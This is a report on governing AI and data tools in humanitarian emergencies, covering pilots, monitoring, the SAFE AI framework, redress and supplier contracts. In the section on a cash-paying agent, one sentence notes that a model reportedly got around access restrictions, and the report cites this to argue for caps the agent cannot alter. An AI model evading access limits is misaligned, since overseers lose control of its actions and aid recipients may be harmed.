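The result depends heavily on the assumption that, without a pilot, nobody notices the failure for all 26 weeks. That can easily happen with a chatbot, since each person sees only their own answer. It is less likely with a table of journeys that many analysts read. The table below shows the result when one assumption is changed at a time.

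| Change to the example | Pilot first unless p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Someone notices a failure after six weeks and stops the tool | 0.56 |
| Someone notices a failure after three weeks | 0.38 |
| The crisis lasts only six weeks | 0.56 |
| The pilot takes eight weeks | 0.68 |
| A working tool helps 500 people a week | 0.53 |
| The pilot gives the wrong answer one time in five | 0.63 |

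Good monitoring weakens the case for a pilot more than any other factor in the table. If the agency would detect a failure as quickly at full scale as in a pilot, it should launch for everyone whenever the expected help outweighs the expected harm (p above 0.38 with these numbers). But few agencies can monitor that well on the first day of a crisis.

A three-week pilot is also unlikely to settle the matter. A working tool would help only 30 people in that time, and a bad one would harm 18. The agency would have to find them among everyone who used the tool and compare them with people who did not. It would also learn little from a pilot in the safest district with the best phone signal if it then launched the tool in the most dangerous district with the worst signal.

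Annan writes that people in crisis "should never be anyone's test case", but a pilot uses one person in ten as a test case. The International Rescue Committee avoided this by having staff score Signpost's answers before any client saw them. An agency can test its tool the same way on messages that its staff have already answered, and start the pilot only if the tool passes. However, the committee's test took six months, as long as the whole crisis in the example, so a test that thorough has to be done before a crisis begins, when it delays nobody's help.

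### Four verdicts

The conditions give different results for the four uses below. "Phone tracing" means finding the contacts of Ebola patients through phone records, as some people imagined in 2014.

| Condition | Movement counts, Congo 2026 | Phone tracing, 2014 | Medical chatbot, no doctor | Agent that selects and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Evidence | yes | no | only from elsewhere | for selecting, not for paying |
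| Least intrusive means | narrowly | no | for some questions | no |
| Lawful basis, notice and refusal | basis likely, notice weak | no | yes, if people ask freely | only with another way to apply |
| Timely checking | yes | partly | no | no |
| Group harm | partly | no | depends on who searches phones | unknown |
| Scope and end date | no end date in the May report | no | agency could write one | agency could write one |
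| Independent stop | unclear | no | rarely | agency would have to find one |
| **Verdict** | **go ahead, with changes** | **no** | **a narrow version only** | **no, unless people decide refusals** |

#### Movement counts in Congo

Flowminder's estimates do well on both the evidence behind them and the decision they inform. The method had already predicted the spread of cholera in Haiti, and the May ranking was a good guide to where Ebola appeared next. Epidemiologists can also check each ranking against new cases, and an unnecessary visit from a surveillance team does a zone little harm.

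The condition on less intrusive means is harder to judge. According to Gavi, the study in *Science* on the start of the epidemic found that publicly available travel times also identified the zones at risk with considerable accuracy. Two of its senior authors told CIDRAP that movement data had predicted the virus's next appearances "almost perfectly". The phone records therefore probably made the predictions more accurate, though a ministry without them could still have drawn a useful map. Cruder substitutes did worse. A zone's population did not predict whether the virus would reach it, and the risk fell with distance only up to about 100 kilometres, then rose slightly between 150 and 200, probably because people travel along trade routes. No individual records left Vodacom's premises, so the intrusion was small, and a small improvement can justify it.

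Notice to subscribers needs the most work. Flowminder told Reuters that it receives aggregated and anonymised records, but its account of its methods describes filtering individual records, each with a subscriber code, a tower and a time. An accurate announcement would tell Vodacom's customers that analysts follow individual phones, identified by code, inside the company's systems, and would explain how to opt out. The May report does not mention an opt-out.

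Some data put groups at more risk than others. A list of zones that traders from Bunia visit is fairly harmless. The maps of Beni, Butembo and Katwa in Flowminder's *Population movements to and from affected health zones* (2026) are more sensitive, because they could show where people have fled. The data behind Flowminder's regular monthly reports on Congo are on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public website where armed groups as well as aid agencies can download them. Flowminder could send maps of sudden movements in war zones to responders first and publish them some weeks later. It should also give the Ebola work an end date, because such arrangements readily take on new work, even if each addition is easy to defend. The partnership with Vodacom has supported the Covid-19 response, estimates of displacement after the eruption of Mount Nyiragongo in 2021 and routine immunisation.

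The verdict would change to no if travel times ranked the zones as well as phone records did, except where fighting or a closed road had just altered people's routes. It would also change if Flowminder began publishing daily figures for each tower, or if the army gained access to the coded records.

#### Tracing Ebola contacts by phone

The World Economic Forum's *Can mobile data help fight Ebola?* (2014) briefly raises the idea of using phone data to find particular people in an emergency. For Ebola, this would have meant listing the phones that had been near a patient's phone. The decision this would inform is clear, since contact tracers need to know whom to visit. The need was real and still is. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from a European society of infection specialists, reports that many new cases in Congo arose outside known chains of transmission.

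Cell tower records could not have met the need for contact tracing. If a patient had 12 contacts and 3,000 phones used the same tower that week, tracers would have had to visit 250 people to find each contact, and would have missed any contact without a phone. Notes on the Responsible Data wiki, where practitioners discussed McDonald's paper, describe the attempt to scale up contact tracing with data as valuable but hard to represent digitally. Asking the patient or her relatives was less intrusive and worked better.

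Tracing also raised legal problems, because it needs data on customers' calls and locations, which Liberia's telecommunications act protected. The country had no data protection authority to stop a project that ignored the act. A list of everyone near a patient would have cast suspicion on whole neighbourhoods at a time when people were afraid of the sick.

Better technology could change part of this conclusion. An app that recorded close contact to within a couple of metres, kept the record on the phone and let people delete it would be worth testing, though it would need far more smartphones than rural Guinea had in 2014. Even then, it would have been acceptable for a contact tracer to ask a patient to scroll through her own call list to jog her memory, because she would have kept control of the phone and the tracer would have learned only the names she chose to give.

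#### Medical advice where no doctor can be reached

The conditions apply only to what an aid agency offers. People in danger may ask their own phones whatever they like, including the family in the Khartoum example, in which a girl has a seizure while her family shelters from the fighting.

A medical chatbot for people who can't reach anyone qualified fails the condition on checking almost by definition. The stakes are high and some mistakes are irreversible. But doctors could do part of the checking in advance by approving instructions, in each local language, for perhaps the 50 most common emergencies. The chatbot would then only choose the instructions that fit the question and ask the user to confirm the choice. If nothing fit, it would say so and pass the question to a doctor, who would answer when the connection allowed. The chatbot could still choose the wrong instructions, so an agency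 would have to test it first on questions in the words people really use.

For well-known emergencies, a printed card might work about as well as an app. It needs no signal and is safe to carry. Carrying a phone was dangerous in parts of Sudan because armed men searched people's phones. An agency that moved its health advice to an app could push people into carrying a phone despite the danger, so it should keep the cards and the radio broadcasts. Ali and colleagues likewise advise organisations to keep other procedures and local knowledge available for when no expert can review an answer.

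The conditions probably give the wrong result for some families here, because even unchecked advice can be better than a guess. An agency would have good grounds to offer open-ended advice without a reviewer if tests in similar circumstances had shown that the chatbot was right more often than families were and that its mistakes were not much more dangerous than theirs. No agency appears to have measured this, and until one does, the narrow version is the better choice. If the chatbot did worse than the card in a test, even the narrow version would not be justified.

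#### An agent that selects and pays cash recipients

Togo's Novissi programme is the closest precedent for using a model to select aid recipients, but its model only produced scores. The AI agent considered here would read applications, decide who qualifies and send the money, possibly thousands of times before anyone checked its decisions.

Vinck and Pham argue that a system should not determine access to aid unless people have a meaningful way to appeal and staff have clear authority to reverse the decision. They cite a cash and voucher programme in north-east Nigeria, where digital systems deepened exclusion because political, gender and digital barriers overlapped. They acknowledge that this is a single example, but digital barriers also excluded people in Togo, where those without a SIM card could not apply.

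A mistaken payment and a mistaken refusal do different amounts of harm, and an agency can design its AI agent to account for the difference. Suppose 10,000 families apply for $50 each, and the agent finds that 6,000 clearly qualify and 4,000 seem not to.

- If it refuses the 4,000 itself and is wrong about 5% of them, 200 families who qualify get nothing.
- If it passes them to ten caseworkers who each read 80 files a day, people will have decided every one of these cases in five days.
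- If it pays the 6,000 itself and is wrong about 5% of them, $15,000 goes to 300 families who don't qualify.

The $15,000 loss matters because the money could have helped 300 other families, but wrongly refusing a hungry family is far worse. The agency can also limit the loss by capping the agent's daily payments and having staff check a sample before each batch goes out. An agent that is allowed to approve applications but not refuse them is therefore acceptable for a first round of payments. The agency would still need a desk or phone line for people who don't want a machine to read their application, a check on whether the 4,000 come mostly from one group, and an outside body with the power to suspend the agent.

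An agency could reasonably give the agent more autonomy if it compared the agent's refusals with those of experienced caseworkers on the same files, in the same place, and found that appeals against the agent succeeded no more often than appeals against the caseworkers. It would be reasonable to allow less autonomy if the agent could also cut off families who already receive aid, since they have planned around the money. Anthropic has listed cases in which its model got around access restrictions, which is a good reason to enforce the daily cap in the bank's software, where the agent can't change it.

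### Do the conditions favour large agencies?

The eight conditions are easier to meet for a UN agency, which has lawyers, a data protection officer and people who can run a test, than for a volunteer kitchen in Omdurman that has only a phone. They could become one more reason for donors to fund the organisation with more documentation. Vinck and Pham already see a growing gap in the use of AI between large international organisations and small local ones, and one volunteer in North Darfur expected people in safe places to pull ahead of those in unsafe ones.

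However, the effort needed to meet the conditions depends on the use. A volunteer who has a chatbot translate a leaflet about the kitchen's opening hours can meet them in a few minutes. The decision is what to print, the leaflet contains no personal data, and a neighbour who speaks both languages can check the translation before it is printed. The permission covers only that leaflet, and a coordinator from another group can refuse it. The volunteer would not meet the conditions if he uploaded the names of 300 families, but he can remove the names for free.

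Large agencies do not always follow their own data protection rules. UNHCR registered hundreds of thousands of Rohingya without the full data protection assessment its policy required.

Small groups are at a real disadvantage in testing, and large agencies could share the work. Marston and colleagues designed their method so that others can repeat it as new models come out. The International Rescue Committee publishes its failures as well as its successes because, Annan writes, "a sector that learns its lessons privately keeps repeating them". A shared test in Sudanese Arabic of the 20 most common relief tasks would spare hundreds of volunteer groups from having to test models on their own. Ali and colleagues add that funders should pay for AI work from dedicated funds, not relief budgets.

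Sharing tests does not fully answer the objection. Vinck and Pham point out that consulting local people achieves little if outsiders still choose the model, decide how much risk is acceptable and control the purchase. A large agency that runs the tests for everyone also decides what counts as passing. Volunteer networks usually have no legal mandate, so the condition on a lawful basis is harder for them to meet than for a UN body, however careful their members are.

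### Would they have blocked useful tools?

Any set of conditions will stop some tools that would have worked. Marston and colleagues found that their models sorted interviews in 94% less time than human coders, which turns 50 hours of work into three. A cautious agency that waits six months loses many hours it could have saved. However, Marston and colleagues also warn against treating interviews mainly as a capacity problem, since their value lies in what people say about their lives.

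Most of the successes described so far would have met the criteria, some of them with changes. Signpost's assistant meets them as it stands. The researchers who tracked movements out of Haiti's cholera area in 2010 had no earlier outbreak to cite as evidence, but they could have compared each week's estimates with the next week's cases before anyone relied on them. Togo could have run Novissi almost as it did, but it would have had to offer people who had no phone, or who objected to the analysis of their records, another way to apply. That would have cost money and perhaps added some weeks, but it would have reached some of the poorest people whom the programme missed.

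Israel's phone tracking would not have met these criteria because it gave people no way to refuse, although it did find cases that investigators had missed. Without it, more people would presumably have caught Covid-19, and a few of them might have died. A government might reasonably reject the condition on refusal for that reason. But an aid agency has no police, no parliament to authorise it and no power to make anyone answer the door, so it can work only where people let it in.

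## Oversight during and after deployment

An aid agency can meet the eight conditions for emergency deployment on launch day and fail them a month later. The supplier may have replaced the model, people may be asking it questions that nobody tested, or tired reviewers may be approving answers without reading them. Someone has to keep monitoring the system, but in many crises the courts and regulators that would normally do some of that monitoring barely function.

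### Four jobs

Oversight involves checking outputs, monitoring the system, hearing complaints and stopping it.

| Job | Question | Who can do it where courts and regulators barely function |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | Is this answer right? | a nurse, caseworker or speaker of the language, on the spot or by phone |
| Monitoring the system | Is it getting worse, or failing one group? | technical staff, or another agency that scores a sample of answers |
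| Hearing complaints | What has happened to people? | a desk that several agencies share, with staff from outside the project |
| Stopping the system | Should it still be running? | a named senior official, the agency's board or a donor |

A reviewer who reads one answer at a time cannot see that most of the errors are in one language. Monitoring all the answers together would show that, but not that a man followed a wrong answer and walked for three hours to a closed clinic. The agency learns about him only if he complains and somebody listens. Even then, the system may stay on if the only person who can switch it off is the manager whose funding depends on it.

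Where institutions work, outsiders can stop a system. Norway's data protection authority stopped Smittestopp, and Coppi recalls that a Dutch court halted SyRI in 2020 because it violated citizens' right to private life. SyRI combined their personal data to detect fraud. In Khartoum, a donor probably comes closest to having that power because it can withhold money, but it is far away and may have asked for the savings that led the agency to use AI.

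A regulator in the agency's home country may also have some power. The EU's data protection regulation covers organisations established in the EU wherever they process data, so a Sudanese refugee in Chad could in principle complain to the French regulator about a French NGO's chatbot. The regulator could act on misuse of personal data, though probably not on bad medical advice. Few refugees will know it exists.

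### How many errors reviewers find

Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 answers a day and 2% of them, or 200, are seriously wrong. At three minutes per answer, checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours, or 63 nurses working eight-hour shifts. The agency has enough nurses to check 500 a day.

| How the agency picks the 500 answers | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| at random | about 10 | about 190 |
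| with a filter whose 500 flagged answers contain 80% of the errors | 160 | 40 |

The filter finds 16 times as many errors for the same amount of work. If the agency holds the flagged answers until a nurse has read them, those 160 errors do no harm, although 340 correct answers arrive late. If the nurses read the answers after the chatbot has sent them, they can only try to reach the people who received the wrong ones.

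Checking a random sample of answers catches few of the errors but gives a good estimate of how common they are. If the nurses find 10 errors in a day's sample of 500 answers, the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 3.6%, and a week of similar results narrows the range to between 1.6% and 2.5%. If a model update doubled the error rate, the nurses would find about 20 errors a day instead of 10, and the agency would probably notice within a day or two.

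An agency that uses only the filter cannot know that the filter catches 80% of the errors, because nobody reads the other 9,500 answers. The nurses could also read 100 of those at random each day, which would take five hours. In a month they would find about 13 errors in 3,000 answers, which would suggest that the filter misses about 20 to 70 errors a day.

The average can also hide poor performance for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are in Tigrinya and contain 60 of the 200 errors. The filter catches 24 of those 60 and 136 of the 140 in other languages. It still catches 80% of all errors, but 36 of the 40 it misses reach Tigrinya speakers. An answer in Tigrinya is then about 80 times as likely to contain an undetected error as an answer in another language. The agency would see this only if it counted errors by language.

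These figures assume that nurses recognise every error they see. A reviewer who meets one serious error in every 50 answers may stop expecting any. Airports test their baggage screeners by using software to insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays, and an agency could mix in answers that it knows to be wrong. If its nurses caught only 70% of those, the filter and the nurses together would stop about 112 errors a day, not 160.

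### The SAFE AI framework

*A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI), which covers all four jobs. The UK government funded it, and three organisations developed it: CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises; the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI; and Humanitarian AI Advisory.

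The framework has four stages. Take an agency that is considering a chatbot to tell people in a refugee camp which clinics are open.

1. **Problem definition and concept.** The agency describes the need without mentioning AI and asks residents whether it has understood the problem. It checks its staff, budget and data, and decides how risky the chatbot would be. A notice board and a phone line may turn out to be enough.
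2. **Design.** It lists the ways in which a wrong answer could hurt someone, agrees with residents what the chatbot must never do, and chooses the model and where to run it.
3. **Development.** It signs the contract, builds the chatbot and tests it with residents in their own languages. It records what counts as acceptable performance and names the person who can switch the chatbot off.
4. **Deployment, monitoring and evaluation.** It tells residents about the chatbot before launch, opens a complaints channel on the first day and keeps checking the results.

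Each stage ends with a decision gate, where the agency formally decides whether to go on. The team that builds the system should not approve its launch. After launch, each review must end in one of five recorded decisions: continue, adjust how staff use the system, send the problem to the supplier, pause, or shut down.

The amount of work depends on the risk tier.

| Tier | Typical use | Time | Main requirements |
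|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | internal advice that is easy to reverse, such as a summary of meeting notes | 1–2 days | a short impact assessment and a short transparency card |
| 2, enhanced | influences whom staff help first, but staff decide | 1–2 weeks | full assessment and card, technical checks, some community involvement |
| 3, high-risk | directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information | varies | all of the above, design work with the community, continuous monitoring and probably outside specialists |

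The clinic chatbot would be in Tier 3, as would an agent that selects and pays cash recipients.

The transparency card is a public record of what the system does, whose data it uses, the test results, who is responsible and how to complain. The agency publishes it before launch and updates it after every incident. McElhinney and colleagues suggest judging whether the card is accessible by asking if a frontline worker could share it with someone during a routine conversation. The card serves what they call the right to know, meaning that people should be able to find out that an automated system is influencing a decision about them, understand how, and challenge the result.

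McElhinney and colleagues' monitoring schedule requires a formal review at least every three months for busy or public-facing systems in Tiers 2 and 3, and every six months in Tier 1. For chatbots and agents, staff must also read a sample of outputs or action logs every month, because a gradual change may not show up in error rates. A model update, a mass displacement or a run of complaints triggers an immediate review. An agent needs written limits on what it may do alone, a complete log, a tested stop switch, and a named person responsible for each automated step. They add that an agency that has recorded no incidents over a long period should doubt its reporting.

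The framework is less helpful in a sudden emergency. It is presented as particularly suited to crises where aid operations are already running, and as a way to help agencies plan for future ones. A Tier 2 system could pass in the first two weeks after an earthquake, but the public-facing tools that people would most want then are in Tier 3, which has no set time and no shortened route. Under the framework, agencies should also pause, redesign or stop when the main reason for using AI is urgency, cost or a donor's wishes, without clear evidence of better results. An agency could still meet this requirement in an emergency if it had tested the system beforehand.

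It is also unclear how much power the residents have. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) says communities should have the authority to require a system to pause or stop. A later passage gives them the authority to trigger a review, and the framework itself reserves all five decisions for a senior agency official. A refugee committee that asked for the chatbot to stop might get only a review. The agency should settle this in writing before launch.

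### The case for independent assurance

So far, agencies that use the framework check themselves. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that this cannot be enough, because even the most capable agency cannot independently verify its own claims and often buys systems whose inner workings it cannot see. People trust aircraft and medicines because someone other than the maker inspects them. They want an independent body to inspect AI used in aid work in the same way, with its costs shared across the sector so that small organisations could use it too.

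The comparison with aviation supports separating the inspector from the agency. But aviation inspectors have the legal power to ground an aircraft, while an assurance body for aid would have only its reputation and any conditions donors attached to their funding. Inspection would also be harder in some ways, because a chatbot that worked in Nairobi may fail in Nyala, where people ask different questions, and the supplier can change the model the week after the inspection.

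McElhinney and colleagues also say that when something goes wrong, independent assurance changes the question from why an agency acted as it did to whether it followed the standard. That would protect careful agencies, but it could also give an agency an excuse, since learning that the agency followed the standard doesn't help a family that lost its rations. An assurance body would therefore need to check both that the paperwork is complete and that complaints lead to corrections.

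The independent body does not exist yet, and the paper asks donors to fund it. Until the body exists, the framework is voluntary, and agencies face no penalty for ignoring it and receive no certificate for following it. The paper acknowledges that frameworks like this one lose force when money is short. It also says that pooled funds, which donors pay into jointly and which are among the channels closest to affected communities, carry no conditions on AI.

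Coppi found that some experts doubted separate AI assurance was worth the effort, because AI features usually reach agencies through updates to software they already have. Under the framework, agencies should list such features and review a system whenever its model changes, which partly addresses this concern but works only if somebody notices the change.

### Redress and UN immunity

A refugee who loses her rations through an AI agent's mistake almost certainly can't take the aid agency to court if it is part of the UN. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives that protection in a particular case. The ICRC has similar protection in many countries through agreements with their governments. An NGO such as the International Rescue Committee usually has none, so two families with the same complaint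 about the same software may have different rights.

Immunity stops a government from using its courts to seize a refugee register or punish an agency for criticising it. In return, the convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle private disputes.

The UN offered no legal remedy to victims of Haiti's 2010 cholera epidemic, which researchers followed through phone records. UN peacekeepers had almost certainly brought the disease into the country. Victims asked for compensation, and the UN told them in 2013 that their claims were "not receivable". They sued in New York, where an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN kept its immunity even if it had failed to offer them another remedy. The UN apologised that December and announced a plan for about $400 million in aid, but donors gave only a small part of it.

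A software company in a dispute with a UN agency can usually demand arbitration under its contract, but a refugee has no such contract. The agency could let a panel of outsiders hear refugees' appeals, promise in advance to follow the panel's decisions, and set aside money for compensation. This would give refugees an equivalent to arbitration without requiring the agency to give up its immunity.

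The Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System, from 2022, are fairly demanding. They require a defined purpose, necessity and proportionality. They say that people should be told when an algorithm has influenced a decision about their rights or benefits, and that a machine should not make the final decision when fundamental rights are affected. But they leave each organisation to apply them and create no body the refugee could appeal to.

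The ICRC's 2024 AI policy addresses similar issues. Vinck and Pham describe it as a practical framework based on precaution, doing no harm, transparency, explainability, responsibility and accountability. The ICRC has gone further on complaints, but in its data protection rules, not its AI policy. People dissatisfied with how its data protection office handled their case can go to an independent commission. The commission could hear a complaint about a chatbot that revealed a detainee's name, but perhaps not about one that sent his mother to the wrong office.

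People also have to know that they can complain. CLEAR Global's *How to hold organizations accountable for their use of digital technology* (2026) tells communities which rules apply to aid organisations' technology and that they can complain when an organisation breaks them. Such guides help, but an agency shouldn't treat a low number of complaints as good news. If 40 people a day receive a seriously wrong answer and one in 20 of them complains, the agency receives only two complaints a day.

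### What the contract should contain

An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. The terms that McElhinney and colleagues consider essential largely match those in Coppi's report for Access Now.

| Term | What the agency gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | the right to inspect the system, its logs and its test records, during the contract and for a period afterwards | nobody at the agency is able to do the inspection |
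| Notice of model changes | a warning, and for risky systems the right to delay an update until someone has tested it | the supplier may not know what its own suppliers have changed |
| Data ownership | control of the conversations and answers, including whether the supplier may train on them | misuse is hard to detect from outside |
| Exit | the data in a usable format, the documentation and a date for deletion | the agency has no other system to move to |
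| Liability | payment when a defined error causes harm | the money goes to the agency and not to the person harmed, unless the contract says otherwise |

*Suggested foundations for a digital service framework in the algorithmic age* (Coppi, 2026) gives an example of how these terms work together. An NGO runs a legal help system for refugees on its own servers. The supplier of its data collection tool imposes an update, and the NGO's security team notices that the tool is now sending data to the supplier's cloud. The NGO isolates the tool, tells staff to stop using it and asks the supplier to turn the new function off. The supplier can't, because the function has become part of the product. The NGO moves to an alternative that its procurement staff had already identified, tells the people affected what happened and how to seek redress, and adds a ban on unapproved AI features to its contracts.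 Few NGOs could do all this, since it depends on a security team that monitors where data goes and a replacement chosen in advance.

Coppi reports that Ireland's Department of Justice got Microsoft's Copilot as part of a larger contract for cloud-based customer service, so nobody assessed it separately during procurement. The minister said that the department had tested it internally. When outside experts repeated the test, most of the answers were wrong or misleading. Asylum seekers had little choice but to use an earlier chatbot, because the department's phone line was closed at the time.

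Contracts can also protect data from governments. UNHCR's special conditions for cloud suppliers (2023) require suppliers to pass on any request for its data to UNHCR immediately, to warn it before disclosing anything, and to try to avoid or limit the disclosure. This would help against a request like the ones Singapore's police could make, but much less if the law forbade the supplier to tell its customer.

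Coppi doubts that aid agencies can use contracts to make technology companies respect human rights, because the agencies are too weak compared with the largest suppliers and no adequate law supports them. McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to reject any supplier that refuses the essential terms. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the ordinary chatbot accounts that most aid workers use, since nobody can negotiate the terms of a personal account. Agencies would probably achieve more by negotiating together, as both works recommend, and publishing the terms they obtain so that smaller organisations can ask for the same.

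### When a supplier or funder drops out

An agency's contract with an AI company cannot prevent interruptions beyond the company's control. Suppose a government used export controls to make the company withdraw its most advanced model for 19 days. A chatbot that relied on that model and answered 10,000 questions a day would leave 190,000 unanswered, unless the agency switched to an older model or another company.

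Funders can cause the same problem. When the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025 and began to dismantle its aid agency, USAID, data systems that USAID paid for went offline. One was the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, whose hunger forecasts help agencies decide where to send food, and its website took months to return. People who had already downloaded the latest forecasts could use them for a while but could not get new ones.

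An agency can reduce its dependence on suppliers by running an openly available model on its own servers, where no company can withdraw or change it overnight. But then no supplier reports faults or accepts liability, and the agency needs staff who can maintain the system. Coppi considers building on open-source software the least risky option but concedes that most aid organisations cannot afford it in the short to medium term. Shared hosting is cheaper, and the UN's computing centre, UNICC, already offers UN agencies several hosting options and a place to test models safely.

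Whichever option it chooses, the agency should practise working without the system. It could switch off the clinic chatbot for one afternoon every three months and have staff answer by phone. If the staff no longer know which clinics are open, the agency has lost the alternative its exit plan relies on.

### Telling people about failures

The ICRC's response to its 2022 data breach, which did not involve AI, is a good example of how to disclose a failure. On 18 January the ICRC discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, detainees and separated families. It took the systems offline and announced the breach the next day. In February it published a fuller account, explaining that the hackers had got in on 9 November, 70 days before anyone noticed, through a known flaw that the ICRC had failed to patch in time.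 Its staff and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies told people about the breach through phone calls, letters and public announcements, and sometimes travelled to remote communities to do so.

The ICRC was slow to detect the breach but quick to disclose it. The disclosure allowed people to be wary of strangers who called with news of a missing relative, and it let other organisations using the same software check for the same mistake. Disclosure also alerts hostile groups that the data are in circulation, so an agency may have to warn the people most at risk before it publishes details.

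Such openness seems to be unusual. Access Now's *Private tech, humanitarian problems* found a widespread lack of public disclosure about procurement, data protection assessments and data incidents. This makes it hard to judge how much harm AI has done in aid work. Some of the experts Coppi consulted said the sector had recorded no concrete harm from AI, and others replied that nobody was systematically looking. The second group has the better argument, because a family that a chatbot sent to the wrong clinic has no form for reporting the mistake. Coppi recommends a shared incident register, which would begin to settle the question.

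### The burden on small local groups

The SAFE AI framework bases its requirements on risk, not on the size of the organisation. Suppose a network of 20 volunteers runs a chatbot that answers 100 health questions a day, which puts it in Tier 3. If the volunteers check one answer in ten, at three minutes each, the review takes 15 hours a month away from their work in the kitchen. They would also need time for technical checks and a formal review every three months, and money to pay residents for their part in the design.

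The rule exists because a wrong drug dose harms a child equally no matter who sent it. Lower standards for small groups would in practice mean lower standards for the people they serve, who often have nowhere else to go. Some experts told Coppi that an NGO that cannot secure its data should avoid digital tools. Coppi rejects this as unworkable because it would exclude most frontline organisations as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

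In the 2025 survey of aid workers, which had more than 2,500 responses, 69% of respondents relied on commercial platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Coppi, and few of those using personal accounts paid for the versions with better privacy and security. Coppi recommends that AI companies give aid workers the safety features of business accounts even when their organisation has no contract. This would help aid workers quickly and cost them nothing.

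The fairest solution for a small volunteer group is for a larger organisation to run the system and take on most of the oversight. The larger organisation would sign the contract, test the model, pay for the reviewers and answer for errors the system makes. The volunteers would answer for what they put into it, such as a list of names they had no reason to upload. Coppi asks where a small group's responsibility ends and its host's begins. A reasonable rule is that each is responsible for what it can change.

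When the larger organisation hosts the chatbot, it controls a tool that the smaller one depends on, so their agreement should include the same exit terms that the host demands from its own supplier. The volunteers should also be able to switch the chatbot off in their own district without asking anyone, since they will usually be the first to hear that a road has closed or a clinic has run out of medicine.
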